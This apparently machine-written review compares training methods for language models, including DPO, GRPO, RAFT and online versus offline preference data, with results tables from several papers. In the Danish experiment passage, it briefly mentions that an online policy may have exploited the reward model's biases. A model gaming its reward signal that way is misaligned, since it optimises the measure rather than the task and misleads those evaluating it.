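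The advantage of a model's own responses is just as fragile. In the single-language runs, it comes entirely from Italian, where the score on one knowledge test rose from 52.6 to 62.0. Across the other six languages, the averages for own and borrowed responses differ by at most a tenth of a point. In the joint runs, leaving out Italian raises the advantage to about half a point.

The responses also differed in quality, with the reward model giving aya-3B's lower scores on average. Aya-3B was the only outside model the researchers tried, and they sampled from it at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. A low temperature makes the 64 responses more alike, so picking the best one improves quality less and the two responses in a pair differ less.

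The same paper also trains aya-3B on its own responses, which provides a partial test. The table gives the change in average score from each model's starting point, first for single-language training and then for joint training.

| Trained model | Who wrote the responses | SFT on the best response | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | EuroLLM-9B | −0.8 / −0.1 | +0.7 / +0.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | aya-3B | −4.6 / −6.7 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
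| aya-3B | aya-3B | −6.1 / −7.4 | 0.0 / +0.1 |
| aya-3B | EuroLLM-9B | Not run | Not run |

If authorship were decisive, aya-3B should have gained more from its own responses than EuroLLM-9B gained from them. Instead, DPO on those responses barely changed either model, and SFT on them hurt both. (According to the paper's text, aya-3B improved under DPO in 11 of 14 settings, but the results table shows 7.) This pattern fits an explanation based on text quality but doesn't prove it, because a smaller model may also lose more from any further training. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM-9B's responses would help decide. Those responses should help aya-3B more than its own do if quality is the explanation, and less if authorship is.

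For English, the researchers also ran SFT on the original responses in the instruction dataset, which EuroLLM-9B had not written. The model scored 56.7 after this training, compared with 56.3 after SFT on its own best responses and 54.4 after SFT on aya-3B's. Training on responses from another source was therefore not harmful in itself. SFT on the instruction dataset did lower scores in most of the other languages, but those responses had been machine-translated, which may have introduced errors.

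A separate experiment on Danish comes closer to testing fresh samples. Offline DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved the average score by about 0.6 points, while an online version that kept generating new responses stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. Zhang and colleagues call this result suggestive and say the online policy may have learned to exploit the reward model's biases. The online run also generated 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 16 about 1.8, so the online run trained on lower-scoring preferred responses.

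EuroEval may also miss some of the benefit. After DPO on its own responses, EuroLLM-9B beat its starting version in 54% to 58% of comparisons on open-ended prompts, depending on the language, with a Qwen model as the judge. The researchers did not report this test for the policies trained on aya-3B's responses.

### Improving the preferred or the rejected response

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied response quality directly in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 with supervised training but no preference training. They collected five responses to each prompt from existing datasets and other models, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained DPO policies that differed only in the ranks of the preferred and rejected responses used for training, with three runs per result.

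On about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, the rank of the preferred response mattered much more than the rank of the rejected one. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares the policy's answers with another model's, and are corrected for length. Raising the preferred response from low-ranked to best increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the worst response was always rejected. Changing the rejected response while always preferring the best one kept the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%. On the smaller Open Assistant dataset, the win rate ranged from 15.2% to 20.9% when the preferred response varied and from 19.2% to 20.9% when the rejected response varied.

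A wider gap in quality could explain part of the first result, since better preferred responses are also further from the worst ones. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets with similar gaps but different overall quality. In these datasets, better preferred responses raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

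This is a serious problem for any experiment that compares a model's own responses with those of other models without controlling for quality. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, DPO models trained on their own responses scored less than one point higher on average, and modest differences in the quality of the preferred responses could produce an effect of that size. But the two papers use different tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

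Pan and colleagues also derived the best policy under the DPO loss when the preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones come independently from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

They take this to mean that the quality of the preferred responses limits how well DPO can do. That is true in their example, where $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, because the formula then reduces to $\pi_w$, but it is not true at the smaller values of $\beta$ normally used. Suppose 60% of the preferred responses are the blotting advice and 40% are the hot wash, while the rejected responses and the reference policy are split evenly. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the blotting advice 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of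 1.5 is raised to the tenth power, and the blotting advice reaches 98%. A contrastive loss can therefore produce a policy that is better than the preferred responses it trains on, although a real training run may stop well before this optimum.

### A fresh rejected response adds no direction

The researchers next kept the best responses from other models as the fixed preferred responses and sampled the rejected ones from the current policy during training. Pan and colleagues proved that when $\beta$ is small, this version of DPO is close to SFT on the preferred responses with an added KL penalty.

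As with the baseline on fresh samples, $g_l$ averages to zero when the current policy writes the rejected response. If DPO's two weights are nearly constant, the push-down term therefore cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_w - g_l] = \mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

The wine example shows the cancellation. The policy gives the blotting advice, the hot wash and the dry cleaner suggestion probabilities of 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the preferred response is always the blotting advice. If the policy generates the hot wash as the rejected response, the three logits change in the proportions (1, −1, 0). If it generates the dry cleaner suggestion, they change in the proportions (1, 0, −1), and if it generates the blotting advice, nothing changes. Weighting these changes by 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 gives (0.8, −0.6, −0.2), which equals the SFT step. If the rejected response in a fixed dataset were always the dry cleaner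 suggestion, the step would be (1, 0, −1), and the hot wash's logit would not change.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves a similar result for SPIN, a method that treats demonstrations as preferred and the policy's own samples as rejected. With a linear loss, the expected SPIN update exactly equals the SFT update. DPO's loss is not linear, so its weights can become unequal during training, which makes the equivalence only approximate.

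Pan and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback are consistent with the theory. All rows below except the first and last use the same preferred responses.

| Training | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 | Instruction following (IFEval) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| SFT on the best responses | None | 35.8 | 74.1 | 57.1 |
| DPO, best preferred | Current policy's own | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
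| DPO, best preferred | Worst, fixed | 36.5 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| DPO, best preferred | High, fixed | 33.6 | 76.0 | 58.7 |
| DPO, low preferred | Worst, fixed | 25.8 | 76.5 | 56.1 |

DPO with fresh rejected responses ended within two points of SFT on all three tests. Using a fixed, clearly bad rejected response added 3.3 points on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA but only 0.7 on AlpacaEval 2. When the fixed rejected response was good, DPO did worse than SFT on AlpacaEval 2. The effect of the negative gradient on data from other models therefore depends on the rejected response and the test.

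SFT nearly tripled the AlpacaEval 2 score here, but it damaged EuroLLM-9B when aya-3B wrote the responses. A likely reason for the difference is that the responses here were the best of those from several models, and the starting model had not yet had preference training. A push-down term looks much more valuable when it is compared with SFT on a weaker model's responses.

This theorem applies when the preferred responses stay fixed and the policy generates only the rejected ones. In ordinary online DPO, the policy generates both, so the preferred responses can improve as the policy does. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite the theorem as showing that online DPO in general reduces to SFT and offer it as support for their Danish result.

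Pan and colleagues also replaced part of a fixed dataset with pairs whose rejected response came from the model itself. This helped more when the preferred responses were good. In that case, replacing 10% of the data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%, but TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points. With weaker preferred responses, the same shares raised the win rate from 25.8% to 27.7% and 27.4%, respectively. They didn't test larger shares because earlier work had found that relying heavily on such data can destabilise training.

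### Mixing authors within a pair

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained only with DPO. For each instruction, they collected four responses from that model and four from a pool of other open models, including Llama, Mixtral and Qwen2 models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 9. They compared datasets of pairs in which both responses came from the starting model, both came from other models, or one came from each source.

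The mixed pairs had the highest average score across six benchmarks, 1.38 points above pairs written only by other models and 2.56 above pairs written only by the model itself. Pairs written only by other models therefore beat the model's own pairs by 1.18 points, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues had also found that an offline dataset needed at least one response from the reference policy to be useful.

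He and colleagues matched the datasets on the gap between the two scores in each pair, so a difference in gaps can't explain the result, but they did not match the scores themselves. In another experiment, pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose preferred response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, even with the gaps held equal. If the other models in the pool wrote slightly better responses than Tulu, that could account for the 1.18-point difference. The pairs taken from other models were also more varied, since they came from several models instead of four samples from one.

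Another test kept one response from each side in every pair but changed which side's response was preferred. The score before preference training is the average of the model's published results on the same three benchmarks.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | ArenaHard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Whichever scored higher | Whichever scored lower | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
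| Always the model's own | Always another model's | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Always another model's | Always the model's own | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

In all three datasets, half the responses come from the policy itself and half from other models, yet the results differ by up to 13.5 points. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learned a shortcut. If one model's responses always win, the policy can reduce the DPO loss by recognising that model's style without learning what makes a response good. Style alone is not enough when either model's responses can win. An experiment on authorship therefore has to control both how many responses each model wrote and how often those responses won.

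The formula for the best DPO policy helps explain why the last row is so much worse than the one above it. If the rejected responses all come from the model, the ratio $\pi_w / \pi_l$ is tiny for almost everything the model normally writes, so minimising the loss tends to move the model away from all of it. If the preferred responses come from the model, the ratio is high for text it already produces, so the model needs to change much less.

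This result appears to conflict with that of Pan and colleagues, who used the same starting model, with preferred responses from another source and rejected responses from the model itself, and saw large gains. One difference is that their policy kept generating new rejected responses. As the policy changed, so did the responses that training made less likely, and the average push against them stayed near zero. By contrast, He and colleagues selected low-scoring responses from the starting model and kept using them, so nothing cancelled the push. The two experiments also used different prompts, preferred responses and tests. Repeating the last row of the table while regenerating the rejected responses throughout training would show whether this prevents the collapse.

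### Giving both methods the model's own responses

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points on summarising forum posts, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers reduced the amount of preference data. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and had GPT-4o judge the summaries on 600 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points near a 50% win rate.

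In the main comparison, the offline data consisted of human judgements of summaries written by various policies. For the online data, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst. To save computation, the researchers drew these samples once and did not refresh them during training. The advantage in this comparison must therefore come from which model wrote the summaries, the selection from 25 candidates or the new labels, not from keeping the samples up to date.

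In a control experiment, the researchers built a new offline dataset from pairs of summaries by the starting policy, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online DPO from the same starting policy then did only about as well as offline DPO. Most of the gap disappeared once both methods trained on the starting policy's own text, even though offline DPO used GPT-4o's labels and online DPO used a reward model's. This suggests that a large part of the original difference came from who wrote the offline data. However, the original summaries may also have been worse training examples, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their quality from the effect of who wrote them.

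In the same setting, the researchers sampled new summaries from the offline DPO policy, labelled them with the reward model and trained again, which raised the win rate further. In the main experiment, an extra epoch of offline DPO on the old data did worse than a round on new samples, so extra training alone does not adequately explain the gain.

If online training helps because good summaries are easier to recognise than to write, its advantage should vanish where both are equally hard. The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and another round of training on its own samples raised the win rate by at most about 1 point. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary, so judging a response required knowing that summary. Another round on the model's own samples did not improve the score, but another epoch of offline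 DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

In the first of these tests, GPT-4o wrote the original two-word summaries and the Pythia policy wrote the new ones. The benefit of the extra round may have vanished because the task was short, or because the policy switched from learning from a much stronger model's text to learning from its own. The word-overlap task avoids this problem because the starting policy wrote the original pairs there too.

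### Why the better source may depend on the model

Sun and colleagues report the widest variation between models. Preference training with on-policy responses was 3 times as effective as with static data for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. A ratio can exaggerate a difference when one of the gains is small, but here the two models also differed in which type of data worked better, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

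Sun and colleagues explain this result by dividing preference training into two stages: preference injection, when the model benefits from diverse responses, and preference fine-tuning, when it benefits from high-quality ones. A model's own samples may lack variety early on, when it seldom produces the kinds of response people prefer. Later, its samples may be better than those in an old dataset. By this explanation, Zephyr was still in the first stage and Llama-3 had reached the second. They developed an algorithm to locate the boundary between the stages and tested the explanation on five models, from the Llama, Zephyr, Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia families.

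The account fits some of the other results. Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had not yet had preference training, learned more from other models' pairs than from its own. EuroLLM-9B, which had already been through post-training, did slightly better with its own. But the borrowed responses also differed in quality, since they came from a pool of open models in one case and a single 3-billion-parameter model in the other, and this difference alone could produce the same reversal even if there were no stages.

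A stronger test would follow one model through training and, at several points, compare training on its own responses with training on other models' responses of equal measured quality. The stage account predicts that other models' responses will work better at first and the model's own will work better later, whereas a quality explanation predicts little difference at any point. Running the test with SFT as well as DPO would also show whether the change depends on the loss. Sun and colleagues used only contrastive losses, namely DPO and SLiC-HF, which penalises the policy unless the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. Their results therefore don't show whether the change would also occur with SFT.

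## Repeating the comparison in online reinforcement learning

In most comparisons between a model's own responses and those of other models, the model generated its responses only once, before training. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new responses as it trains. Researchers can then delay training on each response, or leave the bad responses out of the loss, without changing which model generates the responses.

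Many of these experiments use maths problems with known answers, so a program can check each final answer in place of a reward model. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is based on PPO. It samples several responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation to get that response's multiplier. With that division, if one response in four is right, it gets a multiplier of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every multiplier is zero and the problem doesn't affect the update.

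### Letting the samples age

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested each loss with samples of different ages. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, with a proxy reward model for training and a gold reward model for evaluation, as in the experiments of Tang and colleagues. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. In each round, it generated $N$ minibatches of 512 summaries and then made one update per minibatch, so the last update used summaries that were $N-1$ updates old. Every run made 256 updates, so the policy generated new summaries 256 times with $N=1$ and four times with $N=64$. It trained on each summary once, so a larger $N$ made the samples older without repeating any.

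PPO's win rate fell as $N$ grew, although $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results. But when the researchers plotted win rate against an estimate of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the runs for every $N$ followed roughly the same curve. Older samples slowed PPO's progress along the curve without changing the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. This supports the earlier explanation for why slightly stale samples did harm in Tajwar and colleagues' experiments but not in Tang and colleagues'.

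Clipping may cause part of PPO's slowdown, because updates on the early minibatches of a large batch may move many probabilities outside the clipping range before PPO reaches the last ones.

The researchers then tried other losses. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) sets each response's baseline to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Loss | Push-down term | Win rate as the samples age |
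|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Falls sharply, after the best result with fresh samples |
| RLOO | Yes | Falls sharply |
| Online DPO | Yes | Holds up best, with reasonable learning even at $N=64$ |
| Best-of-2 | No | Falls |

Online DPO and Best-of-2 both sample two responses per prompt, but only DPO performed well on old samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that DPO may tolerate old samples because its loss is contrastive. RLOO's result is evidence against this explanation. With two responses per prompt, RLOO multiplies the log-probability of one by $r_1 - r_2$ and that of the other by $r_2 - r_1$, so it also pushes the better response up and the worse one down with equal weight. (The main text gives one response per prompt for RLOO, but the appendix gives two, the fewest that a leave-one-out baseline allows.) PPO also has a term that pushes responses down, so such a term is evidently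 not enough to make a method tolerate old samples. DPO's advantage may come from other features, such as its fixed reference policy or its lack of clipping.

Best-of-2 also had a learning rate one third as high as the other methods, because it overfitted quickly. This probably doesn't explain why it did badly when trained on older samples, since a lower learning rate changes the policy less between generating a response and training on it, which should make old samples less harmful.

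These results seem to contradict those of Tang and colleagues, who found that shuffling an online run's data usually harmed IPO but not Best-of-2. The number of rounds of generation may explain the difference. Best-of-2 imitates winners, so under the ideal conditions described earlier, each round doubles the number of reference responses the policy is in effect choosing the best from. After four rounds, it would reach the best of 16 at most. DPO doesn't have this limit, because it can produce a policy better than the preferred responses it trains on. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data contained winners from every stage of a long online run, including its strongest policies. Old samples may therefore limit a positive-only loss mainly when they all come from weak policies. An experimenter could test this by training both losses on both kinds of old data in the same setup.

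Old samples harmed larger policies less. Under online DPO, some of the 410-million-parameter runs on older samples ended far from the best trade-off between win rate and divergence, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to it even at $N=64$. A larger reward model did not have this effect. Tang and colleagues, using a different contrastive loss, had also found that shuffling did less harm to larger policies.

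Training on samples that were one update old made almost no difference to performance. This delay occurs in asynchronous training, where one set of processors generates responses while another trains on the previous batch. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on general instructions. Under online DPO, the model beat human-written responses in 57.2% of comparisons both with and without the delay. Under PPO, it did so in 52.6% with the delay and 53.0% without it. On grade-school maths, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO solved 52.6% of the test problems with the delay and 52.2% without it.

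Reusing samples under DPO changed the trade-off between win rate and how far the policy moved from its starting point, whereas sample age alone had not changed it under PPO. With two or three updates on each minibatch, the two smaller models reached a higher win rate from the same number of generated summaries. But at every model size, the policy had to move further from its starting point to reach a given win rate.

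### Refreshing the samples less often

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they copied the policy's latest weights to the model that generates the training responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths, with an answer checker scoring the responses, and separately on chat prompts, with a reward model scoring them. In the offline runs, the generator kept its starting weights, so the responses came from the reference policy. The checker or reward model was the same in every run for a given task.

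The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems solved after maths training and, after chat training, the results of two chat tests judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | Unstable | Unstable |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
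| DPO | 5 | Not reported | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the generator after every update roughly doubled offline DPO's gain on each test. On maths, refreshing every 100 updates was enough to get the whole benefit. On Arena-Hard, the scores in the table rise as the samples become fresher, but with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy that refreshed every 10 updates beat the one that refreshed every 5. Occasional refreshes therefore seem to matter much more than perfectly fresh samples.

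The refreshed runs may also have differed from the offline ones in their reference policy. Lanchantin and colleagues kept DPO's reference fixed in some configurations and updated it along with the generator in others. Each time the reference is updated to the current policy, the log-ratios in the loss return to zero, and the policy can move further from where it started. On maths, keeping the reference fixed made responses collapse to very short ones. Some of the benefit attributed to refreshing the samples could therefore come from updating the reference policy.

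The experiment measures the effect of refreshing the samples only for DPO, whose loss has a push-down term. It includes no positive-only loss, and GRPO, which also has a push-down term, ran only with fresh samples. The researchers added a supervised term for the preferred response to their online and semi-online DPO runs on maths, but it brought no benefit.

### Leaving out the wrong answers

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, kept generating new responses and varied how the loss treated wrong answers. The simplest method, RAFT, samples four responses to each problem, keeps the right ones and runs supervised training on them. RAFT++ also makes several updates per batch but corrects for the age of the samples with PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Their version of REINFORCE uses the same ratio and clipping, with a reward of +1 for right answers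 and −1 for wrong ones. Comparing it with RAFT++ therefore shows the effect of adding a term that lowers the probability of wrong answers to an otherwise similar loss.

The scores are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Push-down term | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
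| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| REINFORCE, mixed groups only | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | Not reported |

Adding the push-down term to RAFT++ lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for Qwen and 3.4 for Llama. GRPO, which handles wrong answers better, beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points. Correcting for the age of the samples helped more, as RAFT++ makes this correction and beat RAFT by 3.8 and 1.7 points, even though both trained on recent samples. Without clipping, the importance ratio used for this correction made RAFT worse.

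Scores also vary widely among the losses with a push-down term. For Qwen, they range from 48.8 to 56.4, and two of these losses score about the same as plain RAFT or lower. Iterative DPO came from a different codebase, which may have contributed to its low score. An experimenter who compared one method of each kind could conclude that a push-down term raises the score by 4 points or lowers it by 7, depending on the methods chosen.

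Xiong and colleagues traced REINFORCE's weakness to problems where all four responses were wrong. Removing these problems gave the largest improvement in training reward on Llama, while removing problems where all four were right helped little. GRPO automatically ignores both kinds, and they argue that this is its main advantage over REINFORCE.

One of the paper's results fits this account poorly. Subtracting each problem's average reward gives every response in an all-wrong group a multiplier of zero, which should help as much as removing the group. But this version did not improve the reward, and it moved further from the starting policy. Subtracting the average also changes the weights within mixed groups. If three of four answers are right, the multipliers change from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −1.5, so the wrong answer counts three times as much as each right one. This reweighting may have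 cancelled the benefit of ignoring the all-wrong groups.

### Why right and wrong answers carry the same information

With enough fresh samples, leaving out the wrong answers should not change the direction of training. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, raising the probability of only the right answers is REINFORCE with a baseline of 0, and lowering the probability of only the wrong ones is REINFORCE with a baseline of 1. The choice of baseline doesn't change the expected update on fresh samples.

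Any difference between them must therefore come from something this argument leaves out. One possibility is sampling noise, because each batch contains only a few responses per problem. Others are clipping, making several updates on one batch, and dividing each response's loss by its length.

Positive-only training can make a policy's answers less varied through sampling noise alone. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, both right, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.50. If it samples the first answer and takes a step of size 0.5 to make that answer more likely, the probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. The policy is now more likely to sample the first answer again, and further samples can drive it towards one answer by chance, although the expected update to the logits is zero at every step. Training only on wrong answers would leave the policy unchanged, because it never gives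 a wrong answer. GRPO would also leave it unchanged, because both answers have the same reward.

A loss can also contain a push-down term without appearing to. *NFT* (2025) uses wrong answers in what looks like supervised training, by fitting them with an implicit model of how the policy goes wrong. If a share $s$ of the old policy's answers are right, that policy is a mixture of a right-answer distribution and a wrong-answer distribution. When $\pi_\theta$ stands for the right-answer distribution, the likelihood ratio for the wrong-answer distribution is

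$$\frac{1 - s\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}{1-s}$$

Making this ratio larger for a wrong answer makes $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ smaller. At the first update, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{old}}$, the log-probability of a right answer has weight 1 and that of a wrong answer has weight $-s/(1-s)$. Multiplying both by $1-s$ gives $1-s$ and $-s$, the weights of REINFORCE with the average reward as its baseline. An experimenter therefore has to check the gradient of a loss to classify it as positive-only or contrastive, because its name and form can be misleading.

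### Accuracy with one answer and with many

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on only their right answers, only their wrong ones, or both. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 maths problems. Right-only training made the right responses more likely, and wrong-only training made the wrong ones less likely. The combined version did both, but gave right responses a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

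They measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while Pass@256 is high if the policy can still solve most problems at least once in 256 attempts. The table gives both for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | AIME 2025, 1 try | AMC23, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
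| None | 63.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 96.9 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 43.3 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 10.0 | 60.9 | 96.9 | 53.3 | 100.0 |
| Both, weighted | 76.6 | 10.6 | 62.0 | 96.7 | 56.7 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 95.5 | 50.0 | 97.5 |

For single answers, wrong-only and right-only training performed about equally well. Wrong-only training was 1.6 points better on MATH, and right-only training was 1.6 and 1.7 points better on the two competition sets. This is close to what we would expect, since the two methods have equal expected updates.

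With 256 attempts, right-only training fell below the untrained model on all three benchmarks, while wrong-only training matched or beat it. The 5.7-point gap between the two methods on MATH is the most reliable, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, and the gap on each is just three problems. The policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly under right-only training but stayed near its starting level under wrong-only training.

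Zhu and colleagues explain this through the update to a single token. Pushing up a token in a right answer lowers the logits of all other tokens, including those that lead to different right answers. Pushing down a token in a wrong answer raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so it keeps the model's existing preferences among them. Training only on wrong answers also stops once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem. With unlimited samples, the alternative right answers would also be pushed up and the two methods would agree, so this explanation depends on having few samples.

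Xiong and colleagues found a similar loss of variety. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, but its entropy fell quickly, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. When the researchers loosened the clipping to let probabilities rise further, RAFT++ kept more entropy on Llama and did better late in training, still without a push-down term. Their only evidence on variety is entropy, since they didn't measure Pass@$k$ for many attempts.

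A loss term that lowers the probability of worse responses doesn't guarantee variety either. Lanchantin and colleagues found that entropy fell substantially on maths in every DPO and GRPO run that updated the model generating the samples. Entropy didn't appear to fall in offline DPO, but they measured it on the generator's responses, and the generator never changed in that run.

The model being trained affects single-answer accuracy too. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning off, right-only training didn't improve accuracy. Wrong-only training raised Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the model's 94.5% with extended reasoning on. Such differences can arise even when the expected updates are equal at the start, because noise can lead two runs to different policies, which then generate different training data.

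Wrong answers seem to help more in these experiments than in those of Xiong and colleagues, where all-wrong groups did harm. The models' starting accuracy may be one reason. If every problem were equally hard, a model with 13% accuracy, Llama's average, would get all four of its answers to a problem wrong 57% of the time, while a model with 63% accuracy, Qwen's on MATH, would get all eight wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Real problems vary in difficulty, so all-wrong groups are more common than this for Qwen, but they should still be much rarer than for Llama. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, and they found that training on wrong answers alone made performance decline after hundreds of updates, while the combined version did not have this problem.

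### Wrong answers in old samples

The two kinds of training stop being equivalent once the samples are old, because the baseline then affects the expected update. When answers are graded only as right or wrong, changing the relative weights on right and wrong answers is the same as shifting the baseline, apart from a change in step size. If a quarter of the answers in the old data are right, weights of 0.75 on right answers and −0.25 on wrong ones average to zero. Halving the negative weight raises the average to 0.09, which adds a pull towards every answer in the old data, including the wrong ones.

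No experiment with two reward values and no importance weights can therefore separate a weaker push-down term from closer imitation of the old policy, because both are the same update. Cao and colleagues give a reason to value the imitation. It stops the policy from overestimating rewards in places the data doesn't cover, so their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy. (*Don't Let Gains FADE* writes the baseline shift of Arnal and colleagues with the opposite sign, as one that strengthens the push on wrong answers, so a reader comparing the formulas should check the direction.)

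*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* gives a mixed independent test. 

In this 2026 paper, Arnal and colleagues' method averaged 48.4% on seven maths benchmarks after training on old samples, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It scored 9.0 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 and 5.4 higher on grade-school problems, but 4.5 lower on AMC23, 4.3 lower on AIME 2025 and 1.1 lower on AIME 2024. The three lower scores came from the smallest test sets, so the differences may be noise.

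Weakening the training signal from wrong answers also limits how much the policy can learn before it needs new samples. Le Roux and colleagues argue that early stopping, a suitable baseline and a KL penalty towards the old data all stabilise training by partly or fully ignoring the wrong answers.

Old samples can also do harm because their importance weights become very uneven as the policy changes. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure this unevenness with the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only about four. They found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates under REINFORCE and GRPO. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and chooses the baseline that minimises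 noise, and it stayed stable on samples up to 128 updates old. Old samples can therefore harm a method with a push-down term by adding noise, even when the push-down term is not the cause.

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* avoids some of these difficulties by using a loss designed for samples from any policy. It reports that accuracy stays high as the samples get older, and that training is faster than with online DPO and a version of GRPO, on tasks that include maths and preference tuning. Like the results for online DPO, these results suggest that how well a loss works with old samples depends on the rest of its form, including how it uses the reference policy, as well as on whether it lowers the probability of bad responses.

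### Forgetting as the outcome

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones. The factor that limits this forgetting may differ from the one that raises reward on the new task, because two policies can earn the same reward after moving different distances from the starting model. Suppose a model gives a familiar right answer 30% of the time, an unfamiliar right answer 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Training it to give only the familiar answer or only the unfamiliar one would make it right every time, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be $\log(1/0.30) \approx 1.2$ in the first case and $\log(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$ in the second. The model's own samples contain the familiar answer 30 times as often as the unfamiliar one, while another model's responses might contain only the unfamiliar one.

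Chen and colleagues found that, in language models, REINFORCE was as resistant to forgetting as GRPO. They therefore attribute the resistance to on-policy data and think the choice of algorithm mainly affects the size of the gains. But both algorithms have a push-down term, so this comparison does not show what happens without one.

Their supervised runs come closer to answering that, because they are positive-only.

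| Training | Source of the responses | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Starting policy, once | Severe |
| Supervised | Current policy, at the start of each epoch | Reduced |
| Supervised | Saved from a reinforcement learning run | Reduced |
| Reinforcement learning | Current policy, at every step | Least |

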